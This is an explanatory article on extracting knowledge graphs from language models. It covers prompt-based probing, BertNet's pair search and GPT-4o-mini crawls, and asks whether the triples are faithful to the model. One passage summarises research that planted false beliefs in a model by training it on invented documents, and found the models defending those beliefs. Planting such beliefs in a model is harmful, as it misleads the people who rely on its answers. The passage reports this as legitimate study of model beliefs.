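# Knowledge graphs extracted from language models: what the triples can and cannot reveal about the model

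## Triples, language models and the claim that a graph interprets a model

A knowledge graph is a collection of facts, each of which names two things and the relation between them. Volunteers have written some of these graphs by hand, and programs have assembled others from web pages. Since about 2019, researchers have also been extracting them from language models, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They query a model many times, sometimes millions, and record its answers as facts. Some researchers want the facts themselves. Others hope the graph will show what the model has absorbed from its training text, which is otherwise very hard to find out. On this view, the graph interprets the model because people can read it in place of the model itself, which nobody can read directly.

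### Triples and graphs

A knowledge graph is made up of triples, which are statements of the form (head entity, relation, tail entity), such as (Munich, located in, Germany). The head and tail are also called the subject and object. Triples form a graph because they can share entities. For example, the triple (Germany, capital, Berlin) shares the Germany node with the Munich triple, so a program can step from Munich to Germany to Berlin. The largest public knowledge graph is Wikidata, which volunteers maintain. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (Ghosh, Giordano and colleagues, 2025) reports that it contains 1.62 billion statements about 113 million entities.

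To look up a fact in a knowledge graph, a user requests every y in (Barack Obama, place of birth, y) and gets back whatever the graph holds. As Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) point out in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, a language model has no equivalent operation. The user has to phrase the query in ordinary words, such as "Barack Obama was born in" followed by a blank, and take the word to which the model gives the highest probability. That word may be wrong, and another phrasing might have produced a different one.

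### Language models as black boxes

A language model assigns probabilities to words in context. A masked model, such as BERT, learns to fill a blank anywhere in a sentence using the words on both sides. Given "Dante was born in ____ in the year 1265", it ranks candidates for the missing word. A generative model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, continues a text from left to right. An experimenter can use the prompt (the text given to the model) to request facts about Dante as triples, and the model will write a list of them. This difference matters for extraction because a masked model supplies only the missing word in a ready-made sentence, whereas a generative model can produce relations and entities that the experimenter never mentioned.

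Both kinds of model keep what they have learned in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The larger version of BERT has 340 million weights, and current models have many times more. No weight has a label such as "Munich", and the model computes each answer from a great many weights at once, so a person looking at them sees nothing like a list of facts.

Graph extraction avoids the problem by treating the model as a black box. The researcher uses the model's output text, or the probabilities it assigns to candidate words, without examining the computation that produces them. This is the only option with GPT-4.1, because OpenAI does not release the weights, but researchers choose it for BERT, whose weights anyone can download.

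Ghosh and colleagues asked ChatGPT what it knows and compared its replies with a graph of about 100 million triples that an earlier project had extracted from GPT-4.1. When asked how many individual persons it knew, ChatGPT gave no usable number; the graph contains about 1.2 million. ChatGPT also replied that it would know more males than females and more about Chinese entities than Canadian ones. Ghosh and colleagues mark both replies as false because the graph has 1.16 females for every male and 3.29 Canadian entities for every Chinese one. They assume that the graph is the better guide to the model, but that assumption itself needs support. The graph also gives a gender for only about 22% of the persons in it, so the ratio of females to males describes the extracted triples and may not describe everything the model could produce.

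### From chosen facts to whole graphs

Interest in language models as stores of facts goes back largely to Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2019), whose *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* introduced the LAMA test. They started from facts already recorded elsewhere, mostly in Wikidata but also in ConceptNet, a graph of common-sense statements. For each Wikidata relation, they wrote one sentence pattern by hand, filled in the subject and left the object blank. The model then ranked about 21,000 candidate words for the blank. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it predicts the missing object in a sentence expressing that fact.

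The larger BERT model ranked the recorded answer first for 32.3% of 34,039 Wikidata facts covering 41 relations. A baseline that ranks objects only by how often they occur with the relation in the test data scored 22.0%. BERT scored 74.5% on relations where each subject has one object and each object one subject, such as the relation between countries and their capitals, and 24.3% on relations where many subjects pair with many objects.

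Petroni and colleagues warned against reading too much into BERT's correct answers, because the model may have learned that two names tend to occur together without having understood any sentence that states how they are related. Triples also omit the scores that BERT gives to competing answers. For the birthplace of the composer Francesco Bartolomeo Conti, BERT ranked Rome first and Florence, the recorded answer, second, with scores identical to one decimal place. A procedure that keeps only the top word would record (Conti, born in, Rome) as an unqualified statement and discard the near-tie.

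A test like LAMA needs an answer key, so it can cover only facts that somebody has already collected. Hu, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization*, call the resulting distortion "availability bias". They take the term from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who used it for people's habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Here the easily available examples are the contents of existing databases, and the test misses whatever the model holds on other subjects.

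Hu and colleagues extracted a whole graph from OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini by asking it for facts about one entity, then about each new entity in its answers. The graph has 342,000 triples with the relation "historical significance", 84,000 with "art style" and 24,000 about hobbies. Wikidata has no counterpart to these relations, so no test built from Wikidata would have covered them.

Extraction on this scale reduces availability bias but does not remove it, since people still write the prompts. Hu and colleagues asked follow-up questions only about named entities, because their early attempts drifted into translations and facts about words, and they based the number of facts requested on how well known the entity was. A graph made this way will contain many facts about film directors and almost none about how to boil an egg, regardless of how well the model can explain it. The results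 are also harder to verify. LAMA's questions come with answers to check against, but openly extracted triples do not, and no one can check 100 million of them by hand.

### What the graph is supposed to show

The idea that such a graph interprets its model has come in weaker and stronger forms.

Swamy, Romanou and Jaggi (2021), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Knowledge Graph Extraction*, propose using extracted graphs to diagnose language models. They complain that LAMA's makers focused on the quality of the extracted facts and ignored what a developer could learn from the differences between graphs. They reuse LAMA's sentences, each with a blank for the model to fill. A grammatical parser turns the completed sentences into triples, and the researchers compare the graphs of different models, or of one model at successive points in its training. A developer who sees where a model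 falls behind can then choose further training data to address the weakness.

This is a claim about differences, and it can hold even if no single graph represents its model accurately. Much of each graph comes from the experimenter's sentences rather than from the model. One sample sentence concerns an advertisement shown during the Super Bowl, and the word to be filled in is "Sony", the company that paid for it. The parser returns (ad, paid by, Sony) and also (ad, shown by, The Super Bowl). The second triple contains no word that the model supplied. Since every model gets the same sentence, such triples mostly cancel out when two graphs are compared, but a single graph read by itself mixes the experimenter's content with the model's.

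*BertNet* (Hao, Tan and colleagues, 2022) fixes a relation and searches for pairs of entities that a masked model scores highly under several differently worded prompts. Typical results are (rice, ingredient for, soup) and (prolonged sleep, potential risk, sleep disorders). The paper argues that pairs that pass this test can count as the model's underlying "beliefs" about the world, citing the philosopher Stephen Stich's 1979 essay on whether animals have beliefs. It calls the resulting graph a "symbolic interpretation" of the model.

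An example from Jiang and colleagues shows why it helps to use several prompts. Given "DirectX is developed by", BERT ranks Intel first, although DirectX is Microsoft software. Given "DirectX is created by", it ranks Microsoft narrowly ahead of Intel, and with a pattern built on "released" it ranks Microsoft first by a wider margin. An answer that depends on one verb is weak evidence of a belief, so checking that answers are stable across wordings removes one source of error. It does less to address the worry that Petroni and colleagues raised, because two words that often occur together in the training text may fit together under every paraphrase.

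The most ambitious version comes from *Epistemic Twins* (Razniewski, Ghosh and colleagues, April 2026), a position paper that argues for building large, human-readable symbolic approximations of language models. It contrasts this approach with the two usual ways of studying a model. Benchmarks measure performance on predefined tasks, while mechanistic interpretability, the study of a model's internal computation, traces particular outputs back to particular weights. In the paper's view, both have the same limit: "one must know what to look for to find it". A researcher who never suspects that a model gives odd answers about minor saints will not write a benchmark on saints or trace an answer about them. An epistemic twin would set out the model's factual content first, and researchers could later search it for answers to questions they did not have when they built it.

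This is persuasive as an argument about search, and the hobbies and art styles in the graph of Hu and colleagues are the sort of unplanned discovery it predicts. Outsiders cannot trace the weights of closed models, so a graph may be the only broad survey available to them. Ghosh and colleagues make that point about GPT-4.1, but at more than $14,000 for one graph, few groups will repeat the exercise for every new model.

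The argument is weaker on reliability. Unexpected findings are useful only if they reflect real features of the model, and the twin itself provides no way to check this. Tracing is narrow, but unlike a list of triples, it can test whether a given part of the network contributes to an answer, by changing that part and observing the output. A twin also depends on prior decisions, since researchers choose the prompt and the rule for expanding the graph before they extract the first triple. And it covers only factual statements, not how a model reasons, writes code or responds to pressure from a user.

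### True of the world, faithful to the model

Researchers in this field use "knowledge" and "belief" almost interchangeably, but knowledge in the ordinary sense has to be true. A belief, as *Rectifying Belief Space via Unlearning to Harness LLMs' Reasoning* (2025) defines it for language models, is a proposition that the model treats as true, whether or not it is correct. In *Defining Knowledge* (2024), Fierro, Dhar and colleagues reviewed philosophers' definitions of knowledge and found that research on language models applies them inconsistently. Hu and colleagues concede that "belief base" would be as good a name for their graph as "knowledge base". They place its contents under the most minimal definition in that review because the graph includes false statements and statements that contradict each other.

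We can check an extracted triple against both the world and the model it came from. A graph's accuracy is the share of its triples that are true of the world, which we can measure by looking at the world itself or at reliable documents about it. Faithfulness is whether a triple matches what the model encodes and how the model behaves, and we can test this only by going back to the model.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model trained on false claims would use and defend them. The researchers took Llama 3.3 70B, a generative model from Meta, and trained it further on 40,000 invented documents mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The invented documents described a world in which bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is about 350°F. The researchers then asked the model for the temperature and had it write code for a smart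 oven and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, where the temperature matters only indirectly. They also told it that its training had included something false and that it should answer from first principles, and they had a second model argue with it over four turns. For most of the false claims implanted this way, the trained models kept using and defending the claim.

A graph extracted from the cake model should contain the triple (cake, usual baking temperature, 450°F). Anyone scoring the graph for factual accuracy should mark this triple wrong, but it correctly describes the model, whereas a triple with 350°F would not.

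Slocum and colleagues also found cases where the second question has no clear answer. A model trained to accept that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, rather than the square, applied the false law when it solved physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text that stated it. When they used a persuasive system prompt instead of training, models adopted a claim in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged. A single extraction query could return the same false triple in all of these situations. Researchers can distinguish them by examining the model's behaviour elsewhere and by testing whether the claim resembles, in the model's internal activity, the statements it treats as true. Black-box methods cannot run the second test.

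Models also repeat false statements that nobody planted. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked models trivia and science questions, took each model's preferred answer and drew 15 more with some randomness switched on. They call an error self-consistent if all 16 answers mean the same wrong thing. Across nine models with between 1 and 72 billion weights, errors that varied from sample to sample became much rarer as models grew, while self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly. Self-consistent errors also tended to be specific to one model. Llama 3.1 70B made the same consistent mistake on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B got consistently wrong. These errors produce the worst triples for a reader who wants correct facts, because asking the model again will not expose them. The same triples may be among the most useful for understanding one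 particular model, since a true triple is likely to appear in every competent model's graph and so reveals little about any one of them.

A triple can also be true without being faithful to the model. Jiang and colleagues noticed that French is the recorded answer for more than half of LAMA's facts about native languages. A model that answered "French" for every name would yield hundreds of true triples that look like stored facts about individual people but are not.

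For most published graphs, researchers have established little beyond whether the triples are true. Ghosh and colleagues judge about 75% of the triples in the GPT-4.1 graph to be true. One of the false ones is (Ohio's 7th congressional district, current representative, William McKinley). McKinley, a US president, died in 1901. An encyclopedia is enough to show that the triple is false, but not whether GPT-4.1 would name McKinley again tomorrow or in reply to a differently worded question. There is also reason to doubt that the model's answers are consistent with one another. Ghosh and colleagues took 100 triples that gave a person's spouse but had no matching triple in the other direction, and asked GPT-4.1 for the spouse's spouse. It returned the original person 9% of the time.

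## Searching for entity pairs that fit many prompts

LAMA supplies the subject of each fact and leaves the object blank, so it doesn't help someone who wants to know what BERT stores about a topic for which nobody has a list of entities. In pair search, the approach behind BertNet, the user names a relation and the program looks for both entities. BertNet scores each pair under at least ten prompts for the relation, so the result depends less on any one wording.

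### Tuning prompts to find the tail

Researchers first combined prompts for an easier task, in which the head is already known. For each LAMA relation, Jiang and colleagues collected up to 40 prompts by each of two methods. They searched Wikipedia for sentences that mention both entities of a known fact and kept the words linking them, so that "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields the prompt "x was born in y". They also machine-translated existing prompts into German and back, which can turn "x shares a border with y" into "x adjoins y". Their system, LPAQA, combines the prompts by giving each one a weight. It trains these weights on about 950 known facts per relation to maximize the probability of the correct objects.

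With LAMA's hand-written prompts, the smaller BERT model gave the recorded object for 31.1% of facts. The best method of choosing a single prompt per relation raised this to 34.1%, and the weighted combination raised it to 39.6%. Changing one word, from "x plays in y position" to "x plays at y position", improved accuracy on that relation by 23 percentage points. At least one prompt in the collection produced the right answer for 52.6% of facts, so the weighted combination still missed many facts that BERT could supply under some wording.

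LPAQA averages the logarithms of the probabilities, and BertNet later does the same. As a result, an object that fits one prompt very badly scores poorly even if it fits another one well. For example, if an object has a probability of 0.5 under one prompt and 0.0001 under another, the ordinary average is about 0.25, but averaging the logarithms and converting back gives about 0.007.

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020), in *AutoPrompt*, dropped the requirement that prompts be readable. Their program places five or seven "trigger" tokens (words or pieces of words) between the subject and the blank. To shortlist replacements for a trigger token, it uses the model's gradients, which estimate how a change in the input would alter the probability of the correct object. It then tries the shortlisted tokens and keeps whichever works best on known facts, up to 1,000 per relation. The finished prompts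 raised the smaller BERT model's score on LAMA to 43.3%. The prompt for the position an athlete plays consists of the athlete's name, then "ediatric striker ice baseman defensive", then the blank.

A search with so few constraints can find prompts that reveal the answer. Shin and colleagues barred proper nouns and known answers from the trigger tokens to prevent the most obvious cases. They still found that when one answer dominates the training facts, the prompt often makes that answer more likely for every subject. On LAMA's music relation, accuracy rose from 0.75% with the hand-written prompt "x plays y music" to 55.42% with AutoPrompt. Some of that gain could come from a prompt that makes BERT favour the most common genre without drawing out anything about the individual musician.

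LPAQA and AutoPrompt need hundreds of known facts to start, and nobody has collected such facts for relations like "is capable of, but not good at".

### From one prompt to a weighted set

Hao and colleagues start with only one prompt and two to five example pairs for each relation. For "potential risk", the prompt is "A potential risk of A is B" and the examples include (candy, tooth decay), (flight, plane crash) and (investment, lose money). The prompt gives the general meaning of the relation, and the pairs help clarify what it leaves ambiguous.

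The program picks an example pair at random, such as candy and tooth decay, and inserts it into the prompt to make a full sentence. It sends the sentence to GPT-3, a generative model OpenAI released in 2020, with an instruction to paraphrase it. It then removes the two entity names from each paraphrase, which leaves a new prompt. It drops any new prompt that differs by only a few characters from one it already has. It paraphrases the remaining new prompts in the same way and continues until it has at least ten prompts.

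Some of the resulting prompts are what a person might have written, such as "A may lead to B". Others still reflect the example they came from, such as "Eating too much A can cause B", which suits candy but makes no sense for flights or investments. The program therefore gives more weight to prompts that fit the examples better. It scores each prompt's compatibility with every example pair and averages the scores. The softmax function then turns these averages into positive weights that add up to one, by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each average and dividing each result by their total.

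Softmax exaggerates differences between scores. If two prompts have average scores of −5 and −6, their weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If the averages are −5 and −8, the weights are 0.95 and 0.05. A set of ten prompts can therefore behave much like a set of one or two. The trained weights in LPAQA were similarly concentrated. For the religion relation, "x who converted to y" had 0.615 of the total weight.

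### Scoring a pair

The compatibility score measures how well a head h and a tail t fit a prompt p:

f = a · log P(h, t | p) + (1 − a) · min{log P(h | p), log P(t | p, h)}

P(h | p) is the probability the model gives the head when both slots are blank, and P(t | p, h) is the probability of the tail once the head is filled in. Their product is the joint probability P(h, t | p), so the joint log-probability is the sum of the two log-probabilities. The constant a controls the balance between the joint term and the minimum term, and Hao and colleagues set it to 2/3. Log-probabilities are never above zero, and a lower number means a less likely word. A value of −1 is a probability of about 37%, and −5 is about 0.7%.

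Take two pairs with invented numbers. The first has log-probabilities of −4 for the head and −2 for the tail. The second has −1 for the head and −5 for the tail. Both add up to −6, so the joint term cannot separate them. The minimum is −4 for the first pair and −5 for the second, which gives:

- first pair: f = 2/3 × (−6) + 1/3 × (−4) = −5.33
- second pair: f = 2/3 × (−6) + 1/3 × (−5) = −5.67

The first pair ranks higher because its weaker entity is more probable than the second pair's. With a at 2/3, the formula counts the lower log-probability in full and the higher one at two thirds. This penalizes pairs in which one entity suits the sentence very well and the other fits poorly. A common word such as "people" fits the first slot of almost any prompt, and without the minimum term it could raise the ranking of a pair with a dubious tail.

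To combine prompts, the program multiplies each prompt's compatibility score by the prompt's weight and adds up the results:

consistency(h, t) = Σ w(p) · f(h, t, p), summed over all prompts p

Suppose there are two prompts with the weights 0.73 and 0.27 from above, and the scores just calculated are for the first. Under the second prompt, the first pair scores −8 and the second pair −6. The first pair's consistency is 0.73 × (−5.33) + 0.27 × (−8) = −6.05. The second pair's is 0.73 × (−5.67) + 0.27 × (−6) = −5.76. The second pair now ranks higher because the first pair scored only slightly better under the first prompt and much worse under the second.

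The consistency score is an average, so a pair can rank high while fitting some prompts poorly, especially prompts with low weights. Calling the top-ranked pairs consistent, as Hao and colleagues do, therefore overstates what the score shows.

### Searching without scoring every pair

The simplest search would score every possible pair and keep the best. RoBERTa, a masked model with BERT's design and a better training procedure, has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens. If each entity is a single token, there are 50,265², or about 2.5 billion, possible pairs, and each needs a score under ten or more prompts. The model reduces this work by scoring all 50,265 candidates for one blank at once, but that isn't enough for longer entities. If the head and the tail have two tokens each, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ combinations.

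BertNet gets around this by searching in two stages. It first ranks pairs by the minimum term alone, averaged over the prompts with the same weights, to collect a large set of candidates. It then computes the full consistency score only for these candidates. In the main experiments, it collected 1,000 candidate pairs for each relation and kept the best 100 after rescoring.

The minimum term lets the program reject a pair after scoring only its head, because the pair's minimum cannot be higher than the head's log-probability. Suppose the program already holds the 1,000 candidates it needs, and the worst has a minimum of −7. If the next head scores −9, no tail can raise that pair's minimum above −9, so the program skips all 50,265 tails. If a new pair's minimum is above −7, that pair replaces the worst one and the threshold rises, so the program skips more as the search goes on.

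The shortcut can exclude pairs that would rank higher under the full score. At the candidate stage, a pair with log-probabilities of −4 and −4 ranks above one with −5 and −0.1 because its minimum is higher. The full score reverses the order, giving the first pair −6.67 and the second −5.07. But if pairs like the first fill the candidate list, the second never receives a full score.

The number of tokens in an entity is not known in advance, so the program tries both one and two blanks for each entity. For a two-token head, it fills the first blank while the second is still empty, then scores possible second tokens given the first. The two-token limit keeps the search manageable but excludes longer names and titles. A graph made this way can contain "tooth decay" if the model's vocabulary splits it into two tokens, but not "Ohio's 7th congressional district", even if the model has learned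 about it.

Extracting one relation from the larger RoBERTa model took Hao and colleagues about an hour on a single consumer graphics card. In the version they published in 2023, they extended the method to more than 400 relations.

### Relations with a qualification or a third entity

The user defines the relation in a sentence, so it can be one that no existing graph contains. Hao and colleagues' most frequent example is "A is capable of, but not good at, B", for which they give the pairs (chicken, fly), (dog, swim), (long-distance runner, sprint), (skater, ski) and (researcher, teach).

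The outputs suggest that the model handles the qualification "but is bad at it" poorly. Hao and colleagues published sample results with their code, and the list of the 20 best pairs begins with (dog, fetch), although many dogs fetch very well. It also includes (frog, swim). Better pairs include (frog, sprint) and perhaps (clown, sing). Pairs further down are often unusable, such as (Cough, lung) and (png, image preview). One explanation is that "dog" and "fetch" are so strongly associated in ordinary text that they score well in any sentence that fits an animal and an action, even one about what the animal does badly. The paraphrased prompts do not help, because about half of the twelve for this relation state only that A is bad at B and omit that A can do B. Another states that the activity "requires explosive speed and power", which clearly came from the long-distance runner example.

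The method also allows relations among three entities, such as "A can do B at C" and "A needs B to C". The prompt has three slots, and the same score and search extend to the third. The results don't fit the form (head, relation, tail), so a graph has to store them as records with an extra field. For "A needs B to C", the published samples include (university, Student Loans, pay tuition) and (human civilization, technology, advance). In three of the top 20 samples, small boats need small waves to float away, to float along and to float safely.

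### How much the extra prompts help

To test whether the paraphrasing helps, Hao and colleagues wrote 14 relations that existing graphs mostly lack. They used four kinds of prompt to extract 100 triples for each relation from the larger RoBERTa model. Three paid annotators judged whether each triple was true, and a triple was accepted if at least two of them marked it true. The accepted share was 0.33 with AutoPrompt, 0.60 with the human-written prompt, 0.69 with the single highest-weighted automatic prompt, and 0.73 with all the automatic prompts together.

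AutoPrompt scored low because Hao and colleagues gave it at most five example pairs for each relation, whereas its inventors had used up to 1,000 facts. Five pairs provide little information for a search over strings of arbitrary tokens. The result is good evidence that AutoPrompt does not suit new relations, but it does not show how well AutoPrompt would do at pair search with enough data.

The averages for the other three methods hide a lot of variation:

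| Relation | Human prompt | Best single automatic prompt | Many automatic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A can do B at C | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| potential risk | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| place for | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.89 |
| source of | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| prevent | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| capable of but not good at | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Average of all 14 relations | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

Using many prompts did better than the best single prompt on nine of the 14 relations and worse on the other five. The average gain was about four percentage points, but results on individual relations ranged from a gain of 26 points to a loss of 20. With so few relations and so wide a spread, the average gain could easily be chance. The 13-point advantage of many prompts over the human prompt is less likely to be chance, although the human prompt still did better on three relations. Most of that advantage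 comes from picking one well-fitting paraphrase, before the program combines any prompts.

The claim that the triples express the model's beliefs relies on agreement across wordings. If most of the improvement comes from finding one good sentence, the accuracy figures provide little evidence that agreement separates beliefs from accidents. The annotators also judged only whether the triples were true of the world. A more direct test of agreement would score the extracted pairs under new prompts not used in the search.

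"Capable of but not good at" is one of the relations on which many prompts did worse than a single prompt. The share of pairs that annotators judged true fell from 0.61 to 0.44, while the share they judged false hardly changed, from 0.19 to 0.21. The remaining share rose from 0.20 to 0.35. It consists of pairs for which no two annotators agreed on true or on false, or which they found impossible to judge. Pairs like (png, image preview) would increase this share, since it is hard to say what they mean.

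### What else shapes the result

Hao and colleagues describe the model as the only source of knowledge in their graphs. This is true in the sense that BertNet draws its facts from the model's own probabilities and copies no triples from a database, but several other factors also affect which pairs rank highest.

Mistakes in the example pairs can spread to the prompts. For "ingredient for", three of the five examples correctly go from ingredient to dish: (flour, cake), (beef, hamburger) and (potato, chip). The other two, (fried rice, rice) and (stargazer pie, pilchard), are reversed. GPT-3 seems to have turned these into sensible sentences about fried rice and fish pie. As a result, four of the ten prompts for the relation put the dish first and the ingredient second, including "A is a dish that contains B as one of its ingredients". The weighting cannot be relied on to remove these prompts,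 because it tests them against the same examples, two of which fit the reversed wording. A backwards triple from this relation may therefore come from the examples rather than from RoBERTa, and a reader of the graph cannot tell which.

GPT-3 also adds its own material to the prompts. One prompt for "separated by the ocean" specifies the Tasman Sea, which lies between Australia and New Zealand, and another gives the distance as about 1,500 miles. One prompt for "prevent" states the relation, but precedes it with GPT-3's comment on its task ("this is a paraphrase of the saying") and leaves a stray "ity" attached to the second entity. Low weights may make many of these prompts harmless. Still, a graph described as an interpretation of RoBERTa depends on how RoBERTa responds to sentences that GPT-3 wrote. If RoBERTa would complete a plain sentence correctly but assigns low probabilities in a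 contrived one, the pair may be missing from the graph even though RoBERTa encodes the fact.

The user chooses which relations to search for, so a relation's absence from the graph is not evidence about the model. The search ranks pairs against each other and returns the best 100 for any relation, even a meaningless one, so it has no output for cases where the model has no view. A user can require a minimum score, but that threshold then determines how many "beliefs" the model has.

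The score itself probably favours common words. A frequent word has a fairly high probability in almost any blank, whether or not it has much to do with the other entity. Davison, Feldman and Rush (2019), in *Commonsense Knowledge Mining from Pretrained Models*, used a score designed to correct for this when they judged triples with a masked model. It is based on pointwise mutual information, which compares how likely the tail is with the head in place and how likely it is for the relation in general:

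PMI(t, h | r) = log p(t | h, r) − log p(t | r)

For "potential risk", a model might give the tail "death" a probability of 5% whether the head is "candy" or blank, and give "tooth decay" 2% with "candy" and 0.1% with a blank head. Ranking by likelihood would put "death" first, but its PMI is zero because "candy" doesn't change its probability. "Tooth decay" becomes 20 times as likely with "candy", so its PMI is about 3. Davison and colleagues also calculated PMI in the other direction, predicting the head from the tail, and averaged the two scores.

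Such a correction might not improve BertNet, because PMI can give rare words very high scores on the basis of tiny probabilities. In LPAQA, Jiang and colleagues tried a related method, adding the probability of the subject given the object, and accuracy rose by no more than 0.3 percentage points. But their task fixed the subject in advance. In pair search, the score also includes the probability of the head, which gives common words a second way to score highly.

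The published samples are consistent with this. The top results for "capable of but not good at" are full of general terms such as "human", "individual" and "young child". BertNet limits how many times each entity can appear per relation (five in the main experiments), which adds variety to the list without changing how any pair is scored. For "A needs B to C", 9 of the top 20 results have the same first word in two slots, as in "strong arms" that need "strong legs" to stand, or "good company" that needs "good friends" to keep. A masked model tends to give "strong" a higher probability when the word already appears elsewhere in the sentence, so some of these records may owe more to repetition than to anything the model has learned about the entities. PMI would not remove this effect, because the other entity does make the repeated word more likely.

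## Expanding a graph from one starting entity

Pair search starts from a relation chosen by a person, but a generative model can also generate the relations. Given the name "Alan Turing", it can list relations that apply to Turing and complete a triple for each one. Its answers will contain new names to ask about. Repeating these steps is called a crawl, after the programs that collect web pages by following links. The experimenter needs to supply only a starting entity, called the seed.

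### Many small questions

Cohen, Geva and colleagues built what they believe was the first graph of this kind (*Crawling The Internal Knowledge-Base of Language Models*, 2023). They used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, and split the work into small prompts, each with a few worked examples.

The first prompt asks for the new entity's relations, after showing several example entities with theirs, such as the hurdler Javier Culson with "place of birth", "occupation" and "sports discipline competed in". For each relation the model lists, another prompt asks for the objects. Some of its examples have the answer "Don't know", to show the model that it may decline. The program then repeats the question using other names for the subject and paraphrases of the relation, which it gets from the model with three instructions such as "please describe 'r' in a few words". Finally, it removes near-duplicate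 facts and treats the objects as new subjects.

Cohen and colleagues ran this crawl, LMCRAWL, from 100 main seeds and 20 well-known ones. The first step gives facts about the seed, and the second adds facts about the entities found in the first. For comparison, they ran a basic crawl without paraphrases or the "Don't know" option. They checked the triples by hand or with automated Google searches.

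| Seeds and depth | Basic crawl: share true | Basic crawl: true facts per seed | LMCRAWL: share true | LMCRAWL: true facts per seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main seeds, one step | 54.6% | 6.2 | 83.3% | 5.4 |
| Main seeds, two steps | 43.4% | 26.1 | 82.0% | 21.4 |
| Well-known seeds, one step | 80.3% | 14.4 | 91.5% | 11.0 |
| Well-known seeds, two steps | 62.1% | 82.3 | 90.9% | 61.2 |

The basic crawl becomes less accurate with depth, probably because a false object from the first step becomes the subject of more questions in the second. LMCRAWL loses very little accuracy between the two steps.

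A separate test on 20 other seeds measured what each component adds. For graphs expanded by one step, the "Don't know" option raised accuracy from 77.5% to 82.9% but reduced the true facts per seed from 12.5 to 10.2. Paraphrasing both subjects and relations raised that number to 13.0. So text-davinci-002 declined some questions that it answered correctly without that option, and rewording the questions recovered facts. A triple missing from a crawl is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the fact. Cohen and colleagues also could not tell which errors came from the model and which from their way of questioning it.

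Expanding an entity with ten relations takes at least 41 calls to the model: one to list the relations, 30 to paraphrase them and ten or more to find the objects. Cohen and colleagues stopped at two steps because going further would take many more calls and errors could accumulate.

### One prompt per entity

Hu and colleagues made much larger crawls affordable by requesting all of an entity's facts in a single prompt. To build their graph, GPTKB (KB stands for "knowledge base"), they asked GPT-4o-mini to "return all facts that you know for the subject" as triples. The prompt includes guidance that a very popular subject may have 50 to 100 facts or more and a less popular one only 5 or 10. They also instructed the model to return an empty list if it does not know the subject. At least one triple must give the subject's type, using the relation "instanceOf".

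The seed was Vannevar Bush, an American engineer whose 1945 essay "As We May Think" anticipated hyperlinks. GPT-4o-mini's answers about Bush mention MIT and Everett, Massachusetts. The program uses a second prompt to have the same model pick out the named entities among the objects, then adds them to a queue. Dates, numbers and descriptive phrases stay in the graph, but the program does not query the model about them. It works through the queue in order of distance from the seed, reaching Alan Turing in two steps and Kyoto in three. Hu and colleagues consider the choice of seed unimportant because general knowledge is so densely linked that any well-connected starting point leads to the same central entities.

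The filter for named entities removes a large part of what the model produces. LLMpedia, a related project that crawls a model for encyclopedia articles instead of triples, publishes these counts for each article. According to its *Munich* page, the program extracted 91 candidate terms. Removing duplicates left 46, of which 29 passed as named entities, and the program queued 27.

GPTKB's crawl went ten steps deep. The program asked the model about 5.8 million names and received an empty answer for half of them. The other 2.9 million yielded 101 million triples. OpenAI's interface accepts requests in bulk, and the program sent up to 100 batches of 10,000 entities in parallel, so the run took 27 hours. The crawl cost $3,500 including trial runs, or about $0.0001 for each correct triple. Hu and colleagues cite an estimate of $2 to $6 per triple for graphs that people write by hand. They also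 wanted to crawl the larger GPT-4o but estimated that this would cost about $825,000.

The wording of the prompt appears to affect how many triples each entity has. The prompt includes the numbers 10 and 50. About 860,000 entities have 10 triples, 66,000 have 50, and most of the rest have close to one of these numbers. The number of triples is therefore a poor measure of how much information GPT-4o-mini contains about an entity.

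### Merging relations, classes and people

Since GPT-4o-mini answers each prompt without seeing its earlier answers, it uses different names for the same relation. The crawl produced 788,000 relation names, including "instanceOf", "InstanceOf" and "isA". To merge them, the program uses an embedding model, which turns each name into a list of numbers and gives similar lists to names with related meanings. The program goes through the relations from most to least frequent and finds the most similar relation among those more frequent than the current one. If the two are similar enough, it merges the rarer relation into the more frequent one.

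How similar is enough depends on how often the relation occurs:

threshold(r) = 1.4 × log(frequency of r) / log(frequency of the most common relation)

The program keeps the result between 0.75 and 0.95. The most common relation is "instanceOf", with about 3.1 million uses. For a relation with 10,000 uses, the formula gives 1.4 × 9.21 / 14.95, or about 0.86. A relation with 100 uses would get 0.43, which the program raises to 0.75, and one with 100,000 uses would get 1.08, which it lowers to 0.95. Rare relations are therefore easier to merge. This makes sense if most rare names are variants of common ones. Wrongly merging a rare relation also affects few triples.

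At least 95% of the 788,000 relation names must have had the lowest threshold, 0.75. The formula gives a higher threshold only to relations used about 3,000 times or more, and 101 million triples can include at most 34,000 of those. The rarest relations, including any that nobody anticipated, are the most likely to be merged into a similar, more common one.

Merging reduced the number of relations to 567,000. The same procedure cut the number of classes, which are the objects of "instanceOf" triples, from 103,000 to 4,715. GPT-4o-mini then arranged the remaining classes in a hierarchy, adding intermediate classes as needed. These steps can change the graph even when the model stays the same. For example, GPTKB's changelog lists a January 2025 release whose only change was an adjusted similarity threshold.

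Hu and colleagues merged duplicate entities only if they were people. Their program compared people with the same birth date and merged two if their names had a similarity above 0.85 and 30% of their triples matched exactly. This can merge "John F. Kennedy" with "John Fitzgerald Kennedy", but it doesn't apply to places, so the river Elbe remained in the graph under five names.

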